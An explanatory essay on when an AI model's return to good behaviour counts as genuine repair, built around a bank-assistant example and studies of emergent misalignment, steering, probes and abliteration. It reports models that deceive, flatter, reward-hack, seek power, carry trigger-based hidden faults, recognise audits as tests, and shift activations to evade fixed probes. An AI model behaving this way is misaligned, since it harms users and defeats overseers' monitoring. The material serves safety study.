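# Recovery or outside intervention: when a system's return to good behaviour counts as internal repair

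## What it means to ask whether a system has recovered

A system that has gone wrong recovers when it behaves acceptably again. In artificial intelligence, as in medicine or engineering, this can happen because the system has regained a capacity of its own or because something outside it is controlling the fault. For example, a patient's blood pressure may be normal only because the patient takes a tablet every morning. An observer who sees only the behaviour may be unable to tell which has happened.

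A correction is an intervention from outside the system, intended to bring its behaviour back to an acceptable standard. Restoration means that the behaviour is acceptable again, whatever the cause. Internal repair is restoration that depends on the system's own capacity, though people disagree about what that requires.

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chat assistant. The developer trains the underlying model further on old advice letters without noticing that many of them are reckless. The assistant soon urges customers to borrow against their homes and put the money into a single company's shares. It also tells people who ask about medicines to double the dose, although no letter mentioned medicine. The developer acts, and by the next morning the advice is sound again on both subjects. It stays sound in every check the developer runs.

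The developer could have restored the assistant's good answers in six ways: giving the model a standing instruction, filtering its outputs, altering its internal activity while it runs, training it further, editing its stored numbers directly, or replacing the damaged model with an older copy. The customer sees the same good answers in all six cases. Whether the assistant has recovered seems to depend on what the developer did, though not everyone agrees.

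### What a correction can change

A large language model is a program that turns text into more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The program passes the input text, called the prompt, through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its weights with the previous layer's results to produce new numbers, called activations, which last only as long as the computation. A model is only part of the product built around it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other components.

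A standing instruction, or system prompt, is text that the developer places before every user's message. It changes the model's input but not its weights.

An output filter is a separate program outside the model. The model still writes the advice to double the dose, but the filter blocks the text before the customer sees it. The assistant as a product has returned to acceptable behaviour but the model inside it has not, so anyone who asks whether "it" has recovered needs to say which one they mean.

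Activation steering changes a model's activations during the computation. In a common version, an engineer runs the model on contrasting texts, such as truthful and deceptive ones, and takes the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction. A program then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at chosen layers every time the model runs.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. The damage at the bank came from fine-tuning on reckless letters, and more fine-tuning on sound letters might undo it. An engineer can also edit the weights directly by finding a component on which the bad advice seems to depend and subtracting it. Restoring an older copy differs from both methods because it replaces the damaged weights with a file saved before the damage, rather than repairing them.

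Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare these methods to ways of changing a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes where the path starts, and steering deflects the path along the way. They judge fine-tuning hard to reverse, and methods that leave the original model untouched easy to reverse. Some forms of fine-tuning fall in between because they store their changes in an adapter, a small add-on set of weights that an engineer can detach.

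The spread from money to medicine in the bank's case has a real counterpart. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It recommended crimes and asserted that AI should enslave humans. No similar effect appeared when the training examples showed a user explicitly asking for the insecure code, for example for teaching purposes. Such broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Much of the evidence on recovery comes from it, because researchers can produce the damage on demand and then try to reverse it.

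### Where a change came from and what sustains it

Calling a correction "external" blurs the difference between where the change came from and what now keeps the behaviour good.

The developer makes all six corrections at the bank, but they differ in what must continue afterwards. The instruction, the filter and the steering must keep acting, and if the good advice lasts only while they do, the result is supported restoration. Fine-tuning also comes from outside, but the developer need do nothing more once training ends, and the new weights are as much a part of the model as the old ones were. An outside origin alone can hardly disqualify a capacity, since all the model's capacities came from outside training.

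A change can also begin inside the system but be sustained by something outside it. An AI agent (a model set up to plan and use tools over many steps) might detect its own mistake and write a reminder into a file that it rereads before each task. That reminder sustains the change, and anyone could delete it.

Faults also have an origin and a support. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless one. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The habit came from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal tended to score answers higher if they contained creature words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired it in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the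 cause. The new model mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, although it never launched with the personality, because the habit was by then in the weights. OpenAI suppressed the habit in Codex, its coding tool, with a line in the standing instructions. It also published a command that starts Codex without that line, so any user can see how the model behaves without the correction.

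An earlier episode shows two ways of correcting the same fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and go along with their doubts, anger and impulses. Late on the Sunday after the release, the company changed the system prompt, which it credits with quickly reducing much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Until the rollback reached them, users were talking to the faulty model under a new instruction, and afterwards to a model that had never had the update.

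The line between a change to the system and a push from outside is less firm than these cases suggest. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows this with algebra. A layer takes incoming activations **h** and computes **Wh** + **b**, where **W** and **b** are both model weights in the broad sense (**b**, the bias, is a set of numbers that the layer always adds). Steering adds a fixed direction **v** at strength *m*, so the layer yields **Wh** + **b** + *m***v**. An engineer who overwrites **b** with **b** + *m***v** gets the same output for every input, so no test of behaviour can distinguish the two methods while they are in place. Most people would still call the running addition an outside push and the overwritten bias a change to the model, and the two do differ in what someone would have to do to remove them.

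### The measurements

Most of the evidence on recovery is reported as the share of answers or tasks in which the system behaves badly, and six of these rates matter.

| Rate of bad behaviour | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Before damage | Tests the sound model |
| After damage | Tests the model once the fault has appeared |
| Under correction | Tests it while the correction acts |
| After withdrawal | Removes the correction and tests again (the withdrawal test) |
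| With no correction, or a sham one | Tests a damaged copy that differs only in lacking the real correction (the matched control) |
| After fresh damage | Damages or presses the restored model again, to see how it holds up and whether it returns (the challenge test) |

To measure the rate of emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues asked a model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score each answer for harm from 0 to 100. A similar judge screened out incoherent answers. This screening matters because a correction that made a model incoherent would also lower its rate of harmful advice.

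A misalignment rate depends on the questions used to measure it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the 20% rate for insecure code comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a list of 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares models across eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, warns that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways. A model whose rate has returned to its earlier level may therefore still differ from how it was before.

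Even when the rates before damage, after damage and under correction are all known, whether behaviour has returned can depend on the measure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the misaligned rate from 0.0% to 40.7%. Steering towards honesty, along a direction taken from the undamaged model, lowered it to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another, roughly halfway back to the original rate. On a separate honesty test, the score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after fine-tuning, then rose to 79.4% and 74.6% under the same steering. Those scores are so far above the original that they are not a return in the ordinary sense.

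An engineer can withdraw an instruction, a filter or a steering direction simply by switching it off. It is unclear what withdrawing fine-tuning would mean. In one sense the developer has already withdrawn it, because the training has ended, and reversing the change in the weights would only bring back the damaged model.

Without a control, a tester may credit the correction with a return to good behaviour that would have happened anyway. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents, observes that an error may resolve without assistance, so a test needs a comparison with no correction. A sham correction checks whether any interference would have helped. *RIPPLE* (2026) tests a coding agent that has gone astray by inserting a critique at a fixed point in its work. A critique that diagnosed the problem and gave a way out added 23.1 points to the recovery score. A generic critique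 of the same length and style added 2.2, so nearly all the gain came from the content. Nadaf used a different sham on a misaligned model, removing random directions from its activations as it ran. This left the misalignment practically unchanged, while removing the directions he had linked to bad character cut it by 36.0%.

A recently misaligned model's quick return to good behaviour can come from a superficial feature of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The models seemed to realign rapidly, but most of that speed disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in response length.

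### Why the answer matters

Safeguards have drawbacks. An instruction takes up room in every prompt, a filter will sometimes block a good answer, and steering for one trait can disturb others, as Ostermann and colleagues warn. Somebody will therefore eventually propose removing the safeguard. A low rate of bad behaviour while the safeguard is in place doesn't justify removing it, because the safeguard alone could account for that low rate. Keeping a safeguard on a model that has been repaired is a less serious mistake, but the developer then accepts these drawbacks for protection the model no longer needs.

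Sometimes a safeguard is lost without anyone deciding to remove it. If the bank's developer published the model's weights for download, the download would include any changes fine-tuning had made to the weights, but not the filter or the standing instruction. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting) therefore has to specify which parts of the system the good behaviour depends on.

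Knowing why a system behaves well also helps predict what it will do in untested conditions, more than a longer record of good behaviour would. If a filter is responsible, failures are most likely where harmful advice takes a form that the filter's makers did not foresee. If fine-tuning is responsible, the system's behaviour depends on how far the effect extends beyond the training examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a particular trigger, such as a specific word. Such a model could have a hidden fault, one that remains in the system but does not show up in the usual tests. The usual tests can also miss a fault that shows in ordinary use. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the flattering GPT-4o update generally looked good before its release, but none of those used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

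### Five views of internal repair

- On the view that restored behaviour is enough, a system that again behaves acceptably wherever it has to work has recovered, and the cause makes no difference.
- On the view that repair must outlast the correction, the good behaviour has to continue after the correction stops.
- On the view that the original mechanism must work again, the process that produced good behaviour before the damage has to be producing it now, so compensation, which reaches the old result by a different internal route, falls short.
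- On the view that the system must do the repairing itself, only self-recovery counts, a return that the system achieves without outside correction.
- On the view that the corrector is part of the system, the boundary of the system can take in whatever does the correcting, and the capacity to correct is then the system's own.

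## The view that restored behaviour is enough

On this view the bank's assistant has recovered once it again gives sound advice wherever customers use it, however the developer brought that about.

One argument for the view is that harm comes from behaviour. If a customer loses a home by following the assistant's advice, no fact about the model's weights makes the loss larger or smaller. Testers can also measure behaviour, since two of them can ask the assistant the same questions and compare results. Zare (2026), a critic of the view, argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that good outputs do not establish good character, but also holds that behavioural tests are indispensable and that claims about a system's character do not excuse it if it keeps causing harm.

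Another argument starts from two assistants that would give the same answers to every question anyone could ask. If someone insists that only one of them is really repaired, it is hard to see what "really" adds. The American philosopher William James proposed a test for such disputes, which *Introduction to William James* quotes: "There can be no difference anywhere that doesn't make a difference elsewhere".

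On this view, the inside of a model still matters. A fault that would appear only in answer to an unusual question next year is still a difference in behaviour, and looking inside the model may be the best way to find it. *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025) argues that behaviour is not enough to judge a system that may be deceptive, so testers must examine its parts and look for hidden values. Someone who thinks restored behaviour is enough can accept this as good advice about testing, while holding that hidden values matter because of what they would lead the system to do.

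### The clinical version

Doctors have judged recovery from brain injury in this way for half a century. The Glasgow Outcome Scale, which Jennett and Bond published in 1975, sorts patients into five categories, from death to "good recovery". Patients reach the top category when they can resume normal work and social life, even with minor physical or mental deficits. Wilson, Boase and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Manual for the Glasgow Outcome Scale-Extended Interview* that the scale's designers chose to assess how impairments affect the main areas of a person's life rather than catalogue every impairment. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the extended version as the main measure of whether a treatment for traumatic brain injury works.

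A rating like this can miss some deficits. Hylin, Kerr and Holden (2017), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Recovery and/or Compensation following Injury*, point out that people who live independently may still have "silent" deficits in attention, emotion or fine movement. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners were much more likely to report a good recovery than a psychologist who had tested the patients. Defenders of the scale can reply that a deficit with no effect on someone's life is not worth counting, and that if it does have an effect, the interviewer should have asked more questions.

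### Ten failures and their scores

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner judged corrections to language models almost entirely by behaviour. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 made the corrections. For each of ten failures, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. For up to 48 hours, they repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its scores on three to five safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

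The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean. Because this multiplies the shares together, a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure.

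| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
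| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents could have found methods that worked only on the benchmarks they were optimising, so the researchers added tests that the agents never saw. On a further benchmark for each of the ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model. The researchers also applied selected methods to larger models. The deception method, which the agents had developed on a model with about 2 billion parameters, also reduced deception in a model 4.5 times larger. This is evidence that the method transfers to other models, but it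 doesn't show that a corrected model stays corrected.

The last test was an audit in which another AI model invented new scenarios, talked to the corrected model for up to five turns and scored its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The corrected models did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length, but by varying amounts. In three-turn audits, the best method for prompt injection cut the score from 8.7 to 2.1, while the best method for deception cut it only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The two methods had closed nearly the same share of the gap on their benchmarks, so someone who saw only the benchmarks would have thought the two failures were about equally well corrected.

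A model can also look safer by becoming less useful. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers gave each version a combined score for ten kinds of harmful behaviour. The version that looked safest scored 48.0, but they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted scored 21.6. "Acceptable behaviour" therefore has to include helping with reasonable requests. The researchers also rejected versions that showed more signs of recognising the audit as a test.

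Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they describe their tests as proxies for misbehaviour in real use. Their agents worked on failures that already had benchmarks, and the researchers warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. The checks on the models' abilities were also coarse, and the one for following instructions could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that check fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

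These models had the failures from the start, rather than losing good behaviour and then regaining it, and the researchers measured how far each had moved towards a perfect score. This history doesn't matter to someone who thinks only behaviour counts, but the model still has to meet some standard. Few people would call closing 26% of the gap on sycophancy a recovery, though it is an improvement.

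### Recovery as the first safe reply

*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) uses a much looser behavioural definition, in which recovery is the first safe reply after an unsafe one. The researchers asked 48 master's students to try to make Minerva-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, produce harmful replies, and kept 597 of the conversations. A second model, Llama Guard, labelled every message and reply as safe or unsafe, so the researchers could plot each conversation as a safety trajectory that shows how the labels changed from turn to turn.

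By this count, 33.8% of the conversations contained an unsafe reply and 14.6% contained at least one recovery. In conversations with a recovery, the model stayed unsafe for about two turns on average and then stayed safe for three or four. The researchers call a recovery "absolute" if it lasts until the end of the conversation, even if the conversation ends soon afterwards.

These figures depend heavily on the automatic labels. Llama Guard agreed with the people who ran the exercise on 77% of conversations, most of them safe ones. If the comparison covered all 597 conversations, the published percentages imply that people judged the attack successful in only a little over a third of those that Llama Guard flagged. Some of the mismatch arises because people judged each conversation as a whole, while Llama Guard flagged a conversation if even one reply was unsafe. But a recovery is a change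 from one reply to the next, and the researchers had no human labels for individual replies. With a larger version of Llama Guard, the number of conversations with a recovery fell from 87 to 66.

Sorokoletova and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can recover after an unsafe reply. It can respond safely to a harmless message, such as a request for a recipe, or to another harmful request. Only the second can show that the model's resistance has returned, because almost any model will answer a request for a recipe safely, whether or not anything about it has changed. The published counts do not separate the two. In the one conversation that the researchers plot in full, both recoveries follow messages that Llama Guard labelled harmless.

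Even the second path is weak evidence without a comparison. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, and its replies are usually partly random. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to each harmful request with a fixed probability *p*, whatever happened before. Its runs of unsafe replies will last 1/(1 − *p*) turns on average. The average in the study was 1.63 turns, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.39. So a model with no tendency to recover could produce episodes just as short. To rule this out, a tester would need to give the model the same request many times, both after an unsafe reply and in a fresh conversation.

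### When the pressure stops

The study points to the general objection that behaviour can improve because the situation became easier. The students usually moved to a new task once they thought an attack had worked, and a user who stays may change the subject. In both cases the unsafe replies stop, but the model is still as easy to attack as before.

The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the assistant gives reckless advice in 40% of its answers about investing and never on any other subject. If 20% of all questions are about investing, 8% of its answers are reckless. Then the stock market falls, customers lose interest, and only 5% of questions are about investing. The rate of reckless answers drops to 2%, although nobody has changed the assistant.

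The overall rate of bad behaviour is the sum, across all kinds of situation, of how often each one arises multiplied by how often the system misbehaves in it. A change in either factor can lower the total, so an observer who sees only the total can't tell whether the system has changed or its users have.

### Testing more widely

A defender of the view can answer that recovery means behaving well across a fixed range of situations, including the ones that caused trouble before. The developer should ask the assistant as many questions about investing as before the crash, then try other subjects and other ways of asking. Hylin and colleagues report that some researchers who study brain injury in animals similarly warn that one or two measures of behaviour can mislead, and recommend a battery of tests.

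Chen and colleagues show how much the range matters. They let one team of agents optimise against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others the team had never seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. They repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, and again almost none of the improvement carried over to other tests.

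This is a good answer to the objection, but it makes the view less simple, because the claim that a system has recovered is now about what it would do in situations that may not have arisen. Wilson and colleagues already tell raters who use the Glasgow scale to consider what patients could do as well as what they actually do, so a patient whose family never leaves them alone can still count as independent if the patient could manage alone for a day. For AI models, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that evaluators rarely examine the step from a limited set of tests to a claim about the system itself. A fault that appears only in special contexts can go unnoticed at that step.

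Testers also need some idea of what causes a fault in order to choose which situations to test. Chen and colleagues score only behaviour, but they required each of their unseen benchmarks to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks that the agents had optimised. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, because a fix for one may not work on the other.

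The developer must also decide whether the range includes situations in which the correction is absent. If the bank's filter will run for as long as the assistant does, the developer does not need to test the assistant without it. Otherwise, the range should include how the assistant behaves without the filter.

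## The view that repair must outlast the correction

People who hold this view count restored behaviour as repair only if it continues after the correction stops. If the bank's assistant gives reckless advice again as soon as the developer deletes the standing instruction, they classify its earlier improvement as supported restoration.

It doesn't matter if the instruction will always be there, because the question is now about the model, not the service the bank builds around it.

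### Masks and finks

Philosophers call a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain circumstances a disposition. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck. Two well-known examples show that the obvious definition of a disposition is wrong. Under that definition, which is a conditional, an object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if the stimulus occurred.

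Mark Johnston described the first in 1992. If someone packs a fragile glass in foam, the glass will not break when struck, so the conditional is false, but the glass is as fragile as before. The foam masks its fragility, which means it blocks the disposition's effect without removing the disposition.

In 1994, C. B. Martin published an example about a live wire, which is disposed to pass current to any conductor that touches it. He imagined a device, an "electro-fink", that senses the touch and cuts the power at that instant. The wire is live until someone touches it, so nobody gets a shock. In general, a fink removes a disposition just as something would trigger it.

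David Lewis proposed a revised definition in 1997. Roughly, an object has a disposition if one of its internal properties would cause the response to the stimulus, provided the object kept that property for long enough. This handles the fink, since the wire would pass current if it stayed live, but not the mask, because the glass in foam keeps its brittle structure and still doesn't break.

Several of the bank's corrections are masks. A standing instruction is present for every question but leaves the weights unchanged, much as foam surrounds a glass without toughening it. Steering that runs on every answer also leaves the weights unchanged. An output filter masks the fault in the product rather than in the model.

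A finkish correction would switch on only when needed. Suppose a small program reads each question and, if it concerns money or medicine, attaches an adapter that makes the model give sound advice. The program detaches the adapter after the model answers. The damaged weights are uncorrected nearly all the time, but never when the model is answering a question that would expose the damage.

To find out what the model itself is disposed to do, a tester has to remove the correction and then ask the questions that used to cause trouble, since neither step is enough alone. If the developer deletes the instruction but asks only about the weather, the answer will be fine whether or not the fault remains.

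### How doctors test for dependence on a drug

Doctors need to know whether patients who are well on a drug would stay well without it. They often find out with a randomized withdrawal trial, which has four steps:

1. Everyone takes the drug, and everyone knows it.
2. After a set period, the researchers keep only the patients who have improved and stayed stable.
3. They assign these patients at random either to continue the drug or to switch to a placebo, and nobody involved knows who is taking which.
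4. They compare how many relapse in each group.

*Efficacy of Esketamine Nasal Spray Plus Oral Antidepressant Treatment for Relapse Prevention* (Daly, Trivedi and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of this kind in people whose depression had resisted other treatment. According to the summary in *Exploring Esketamine's Therapeutic Outcomes as an FDA-Designated Breakthrough for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, 705 adults enrolled and 297 were stable after 16 weeks. Some of the 297 were in remission, and the rest had responded to the drug without reaching it.

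| Condition when withdrawal began | Relapsed on continued esketamine | Relapsed on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Stable remission (176 patients) | 26.7% | 45.3% |
| Stable response (121 patients) | 25.8% | 57.6% |

About a quarter of the matched controls, who continued esketamine, relapsed anyway, so losing the drug cannot explain every relapse in the placebo group. Withdrawal raised the relapse rate by 18.6 percentage points among patients in remission and by 31.8 points among those not in remission, which suggests that more of the latter group's improvement depended on the drug.

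More than half of the patients in remission who switched to placebo did not relapse during the trial. By this view, their recovery seems to have outlasted the correction. But everyone in the trial also kept taking an oral antidepressant, so it tested only whether they could do without the esketamine spray. Their staying well also doesn't show that esketamine cured them, since some might have recovered without it, and the trial treated everyone at the start, which left no untreated group for comparison.

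### Two objections to withdrawal trials

Stopping a drug can itself make people ill. Moncrieff (2015), in *Antipsychotic Maintenance Treatment*, argues that trials of antipsychotic drugs have largely ignored this. Withdrawal often brings anxiety and agitation, which a doctor may mistake for a relapse. It may also cause real relapses. People with bipolar disorder who stop long-term lithium are more likely to relapse than they were before they started it. If the same is true of other drugs, a trial could show more relapses among people switched to placebo even if the drug had never helped.

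In *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder*, Tsai, Rosenlicht and colleagues (2011) suspect that this happened in a trial whose placebo group stopped the drug abruptly. Of the 83 patients in that group, 19 had a manic relapse in the first 26 weeks and only four in the next 74. Three patients still taking the drug also relapsed in those later weeks, so nearly all of its apparent benefit came soon after the withdrawal.

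This pattern fits the objection but doesn't prove it. Only 27 of the 83 entered the later phase and five completed it, so far fewer people were left to relapse. The patients most likely to relapse would also tend to do so early, whether because of the withdrawal or because they still needed the drug.

The other objection concerns how patients are selected. In the aripiprazole trial, 161 of the 567 people who began the first phase reached the randomized one. Most of the rest had dropped out, some because of side effects and some because the drug did not work. Xie, Pu and Sun (2026) note in *Intranasal esketamine plus oral antidepressant for treatment-resistant depression* that results from patients selected in this way may exaggerate how well a drug would work for everyone who starts it.

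That is a serious problem for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug. It matters less for the question of repair, which arises only for patients who have got better. Comparing those who continue the drug with those who stop is fair, as long as withdrawal itself does no harm.

Roche, Naran and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta‐analysis of antipsychotic discontinuation in dementia*, looked for both effects across nine trials with 682 patients. Patients who stopped their drugs were 1.52 times as likely to relapse as those who continued. The researchers had expected a larger increase in relapse in the trials that selected responders than in those that took long-term users off their drugs, but found no difference. The speed of withdrawal made no detectable difference either. But nine small trials can easily miss such effects, and none withdrew the drug over more than two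 weeks. Moncrieff suspects even four weeks is too fast for people who have taken antipsychotics for years.

The result can also depend on how long researchers wait before measuring it. Moncrieff describes a Dutch trial in people who had recovered from a first episode of psychosis. After 18 months, those assigned to reduce or stop their drugs had relapsed more often than those assigned to continue. After seven years the relapse rates were equal, and 40% of those assigned to reduce or stop had fully recovered socially, compared with 18% of those assigned to continue. Anyone who holds this view therefore needs to specify how long the repair must last after the correction ends.

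### Withdrawing an instruction or a steering direction

An instruction does not change a model's weights. If the developer deletes the instruction and starts a new conversation, the model performs the same computation it would have performed before the instruction existed. The rate of bad behaviour must therefore return to what it was after the damage and before the instruction was added, apart from chance variation. The same is true of steering, so removing either one does not cause a rebound like the one that can occur when a patient stops taking a drug to which the body has adapted over months.

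On this view, then, an instruction, a filter or a steering direction can never count as repair, and the developer knows this before running any test. A withdrawal test is still useful when several corrections are active at once and nobody is sure which of them matters. It also shows how large the remaining fault is.

A correction can still affect a model's answers after it is withdrawn if the same conversation continues. Suppose a customer gets ten sound answers and the developer then deletes the corrective instruction. The model still reads those ten answers before it writes the eleventh, and they may keep its advice sound for a while. Testers should therefore start a new conversation after withdrawing a correction. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, they should also clear any notes it made under the correction.

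A problem closer to the lithium one could arise if the developer trained the model further while the steering was on. Training would then adjust the weights to work together with the steering. Switching the steering off might leave the model worse than it was before the steering began, and a tester who saw this could overestimate the original fault. To check for this, the developer could give a second copy the same training without steering.

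Selection is easier to avoid with models than with patients. A patient either continues the drug or stops, but a developer can copy a model, keep the correction in one copy and remove it from the other, and test both on the same questions. The developer also doesn't need to discard the cases in which the correction failed.

Selection can still distort the result. If the developer tries 50 steering directions on 100 questions and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck, so the rate of bad answers will probably rise on new questions even with the steering on. A developer who switches the steering off when moving to new questions may blame the whole rise on its removal. The developer can avoid this mistake as doctors do, by keeping the correction running in one copy of the model and comparing it with the copy where the correction has been withdrawn.

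### When there is nothing to withdraw

After a developer corrects a model by fine-tuning it, there is no ongoing correction to switch off to test whether the good behaviour lasts without it. Undoing the fine-tuning would only recreate the damaged model, and waiting wouldn't test this either, because the weights stay fixed.

Models are often trained further after a correction. A company that downloads one may fine-tune it on customer emails or legal documents without considering the fault that someone else corrected. The closest equivalent to a withdrawal test is therefore to train the corrected model on ordinary material and check whether it still behaves well.

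Researchers at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen did this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, and damaged it by "abliteration", which removes from the weights a direction linked to refusal. Its answers to harmful requests then scored 0.76 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

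The researchers used probes to correct the damage. These are small classifiers that read a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. At each training step, the model wrote some answers, the probes scored its activations, and training adjusted an adapter to lower the scores. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the activations soon shifted so that the probes no longer flagged them, and the model still helped with harmful requests. When they kept updating the probes, the model's behaviour improved. The corrected model seldom refused outright. For example, it answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish".

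The correction looked robust at first. When the researchers applied abliteration again to test it, the harmfulness scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes changed by −0.03 to +0.07. The same attack raised the ordinary Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

The researchers then fine-tuned the ordinary model and four corrected models on 400 conversations. The conversations were all harmless in one version of the test and included some harmful ones in others. The table shows the scores for the ordinary model and for two models they had corrected with a set of 16 probes.

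| Model | Before further training | After harmless conversations only | After conversations of which 20% were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never damaged | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Corrected, probes continuously updated | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Corrected, probes refitted from scratch at each step | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Harmless training alone undid the correction in all four models. The largest change, from 0.08 to 0.91, was in the score of a model that the researchers had corrected with a single probe. The ordinary model barely changed, so the harmless conversations were not enough to make a sound model behave badly. The researchers suggest that the correction was a small change to the weights that further training easily overrode, but they have not tested this.

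The ordinary model is a good control for the effect of the extra training, but it had never been damaged. The experiment therefore can't show whether another correction, such as training the damaged model on examples of refusal, would have lasted longer. It does show that resistance to one kind of new damage is a poor guide to durability, since the same models withstood abliteration but lost all of the repair after training on 400 harmless conversations.

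In the last column, where a fifth of the training conversations were harmful, the model that had never been damaged became about as harmful as the others. Requiring repair to survive any further training would therefore set the standard too high, because even a sound model would fail. A more reasonable standard is that restored behaviour should last as well as the same behaviour does in an undamaged model given the same training. The corrected models clearly failed this standard when trained on harmless conversations. When trained on the mixed ones, one did better than the undamaged model, and the others did no worse or only slightly worse.

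### A correction that persists by construction

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked on models that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on medical, legal or financial material. Their method, SPECTRA, changes the weights to restore refusal without any training.

They first take a refusal direction, **r**, from the original model by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, as engineers do for steering. They then find which part of a chosen layer's output in the fine-tuned model is most active on harmful prompts. A matrix **Π** keeps that part and discards the rest. If **W** is the layer's weight matrix, the new matrix is:

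**W′** = **W** + *α* **r** **r**ᵀ **Π** **W**

The number *α* scales the edit. A layer that used to output **h** now outputs **h** + *β***r**, where *β* = *α* **r**ᵀ**Πh**. The edit therefore has the same effect as steering along **r**, except that the strength *β* depends on the input. *β* should be large for a harmful prompt and close to zero for a harmless one.

The edit's effect varied by model. In a version of Google's Gemma 2 fine-tuned on financial data, it cut the success rate of an automated attack from 66% to 1% and the success rate of harmful requests about finance from 71.8% to 7.0%. Needless refusals rose by only 1.3 percentage points. In a financial version of Llama 2, the two success rates fell only from 62% to 47% and from 8.5% to 7.1%.

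The edit stays in place after the developer stops intervening, so it counts as repair if repair only has to outlast the intervention. Steering that added *β***r** while the model ran would give the same answers and differ only in where the correction is stored, but on this view it would be mere support.

A defender of the view can reply that it matters where the correction is stored. Someone could lose the steering program or forget to run it, whereas undoing the edit would take a further change to the weights. This is an advantage for safety. But a pacemaker also stays in place without anyone's attention, and few people would say that it has healed the heart, so it is less clear that permanence distinguishes a model that has recovered from one that has not.

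Chhabra and colleagues found that, before their edit, the layer they targeted in the medical version of Llama 2 was writing roughly a quarter less of the refusal signal on harmful prompts than it did in the original model. Almost all of that loss came from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal, not from the layer's own weights. They write that the edit "restores a signal that upstream layers no longer deliver". The earlier layers remain as the medical fine-tuning left them.

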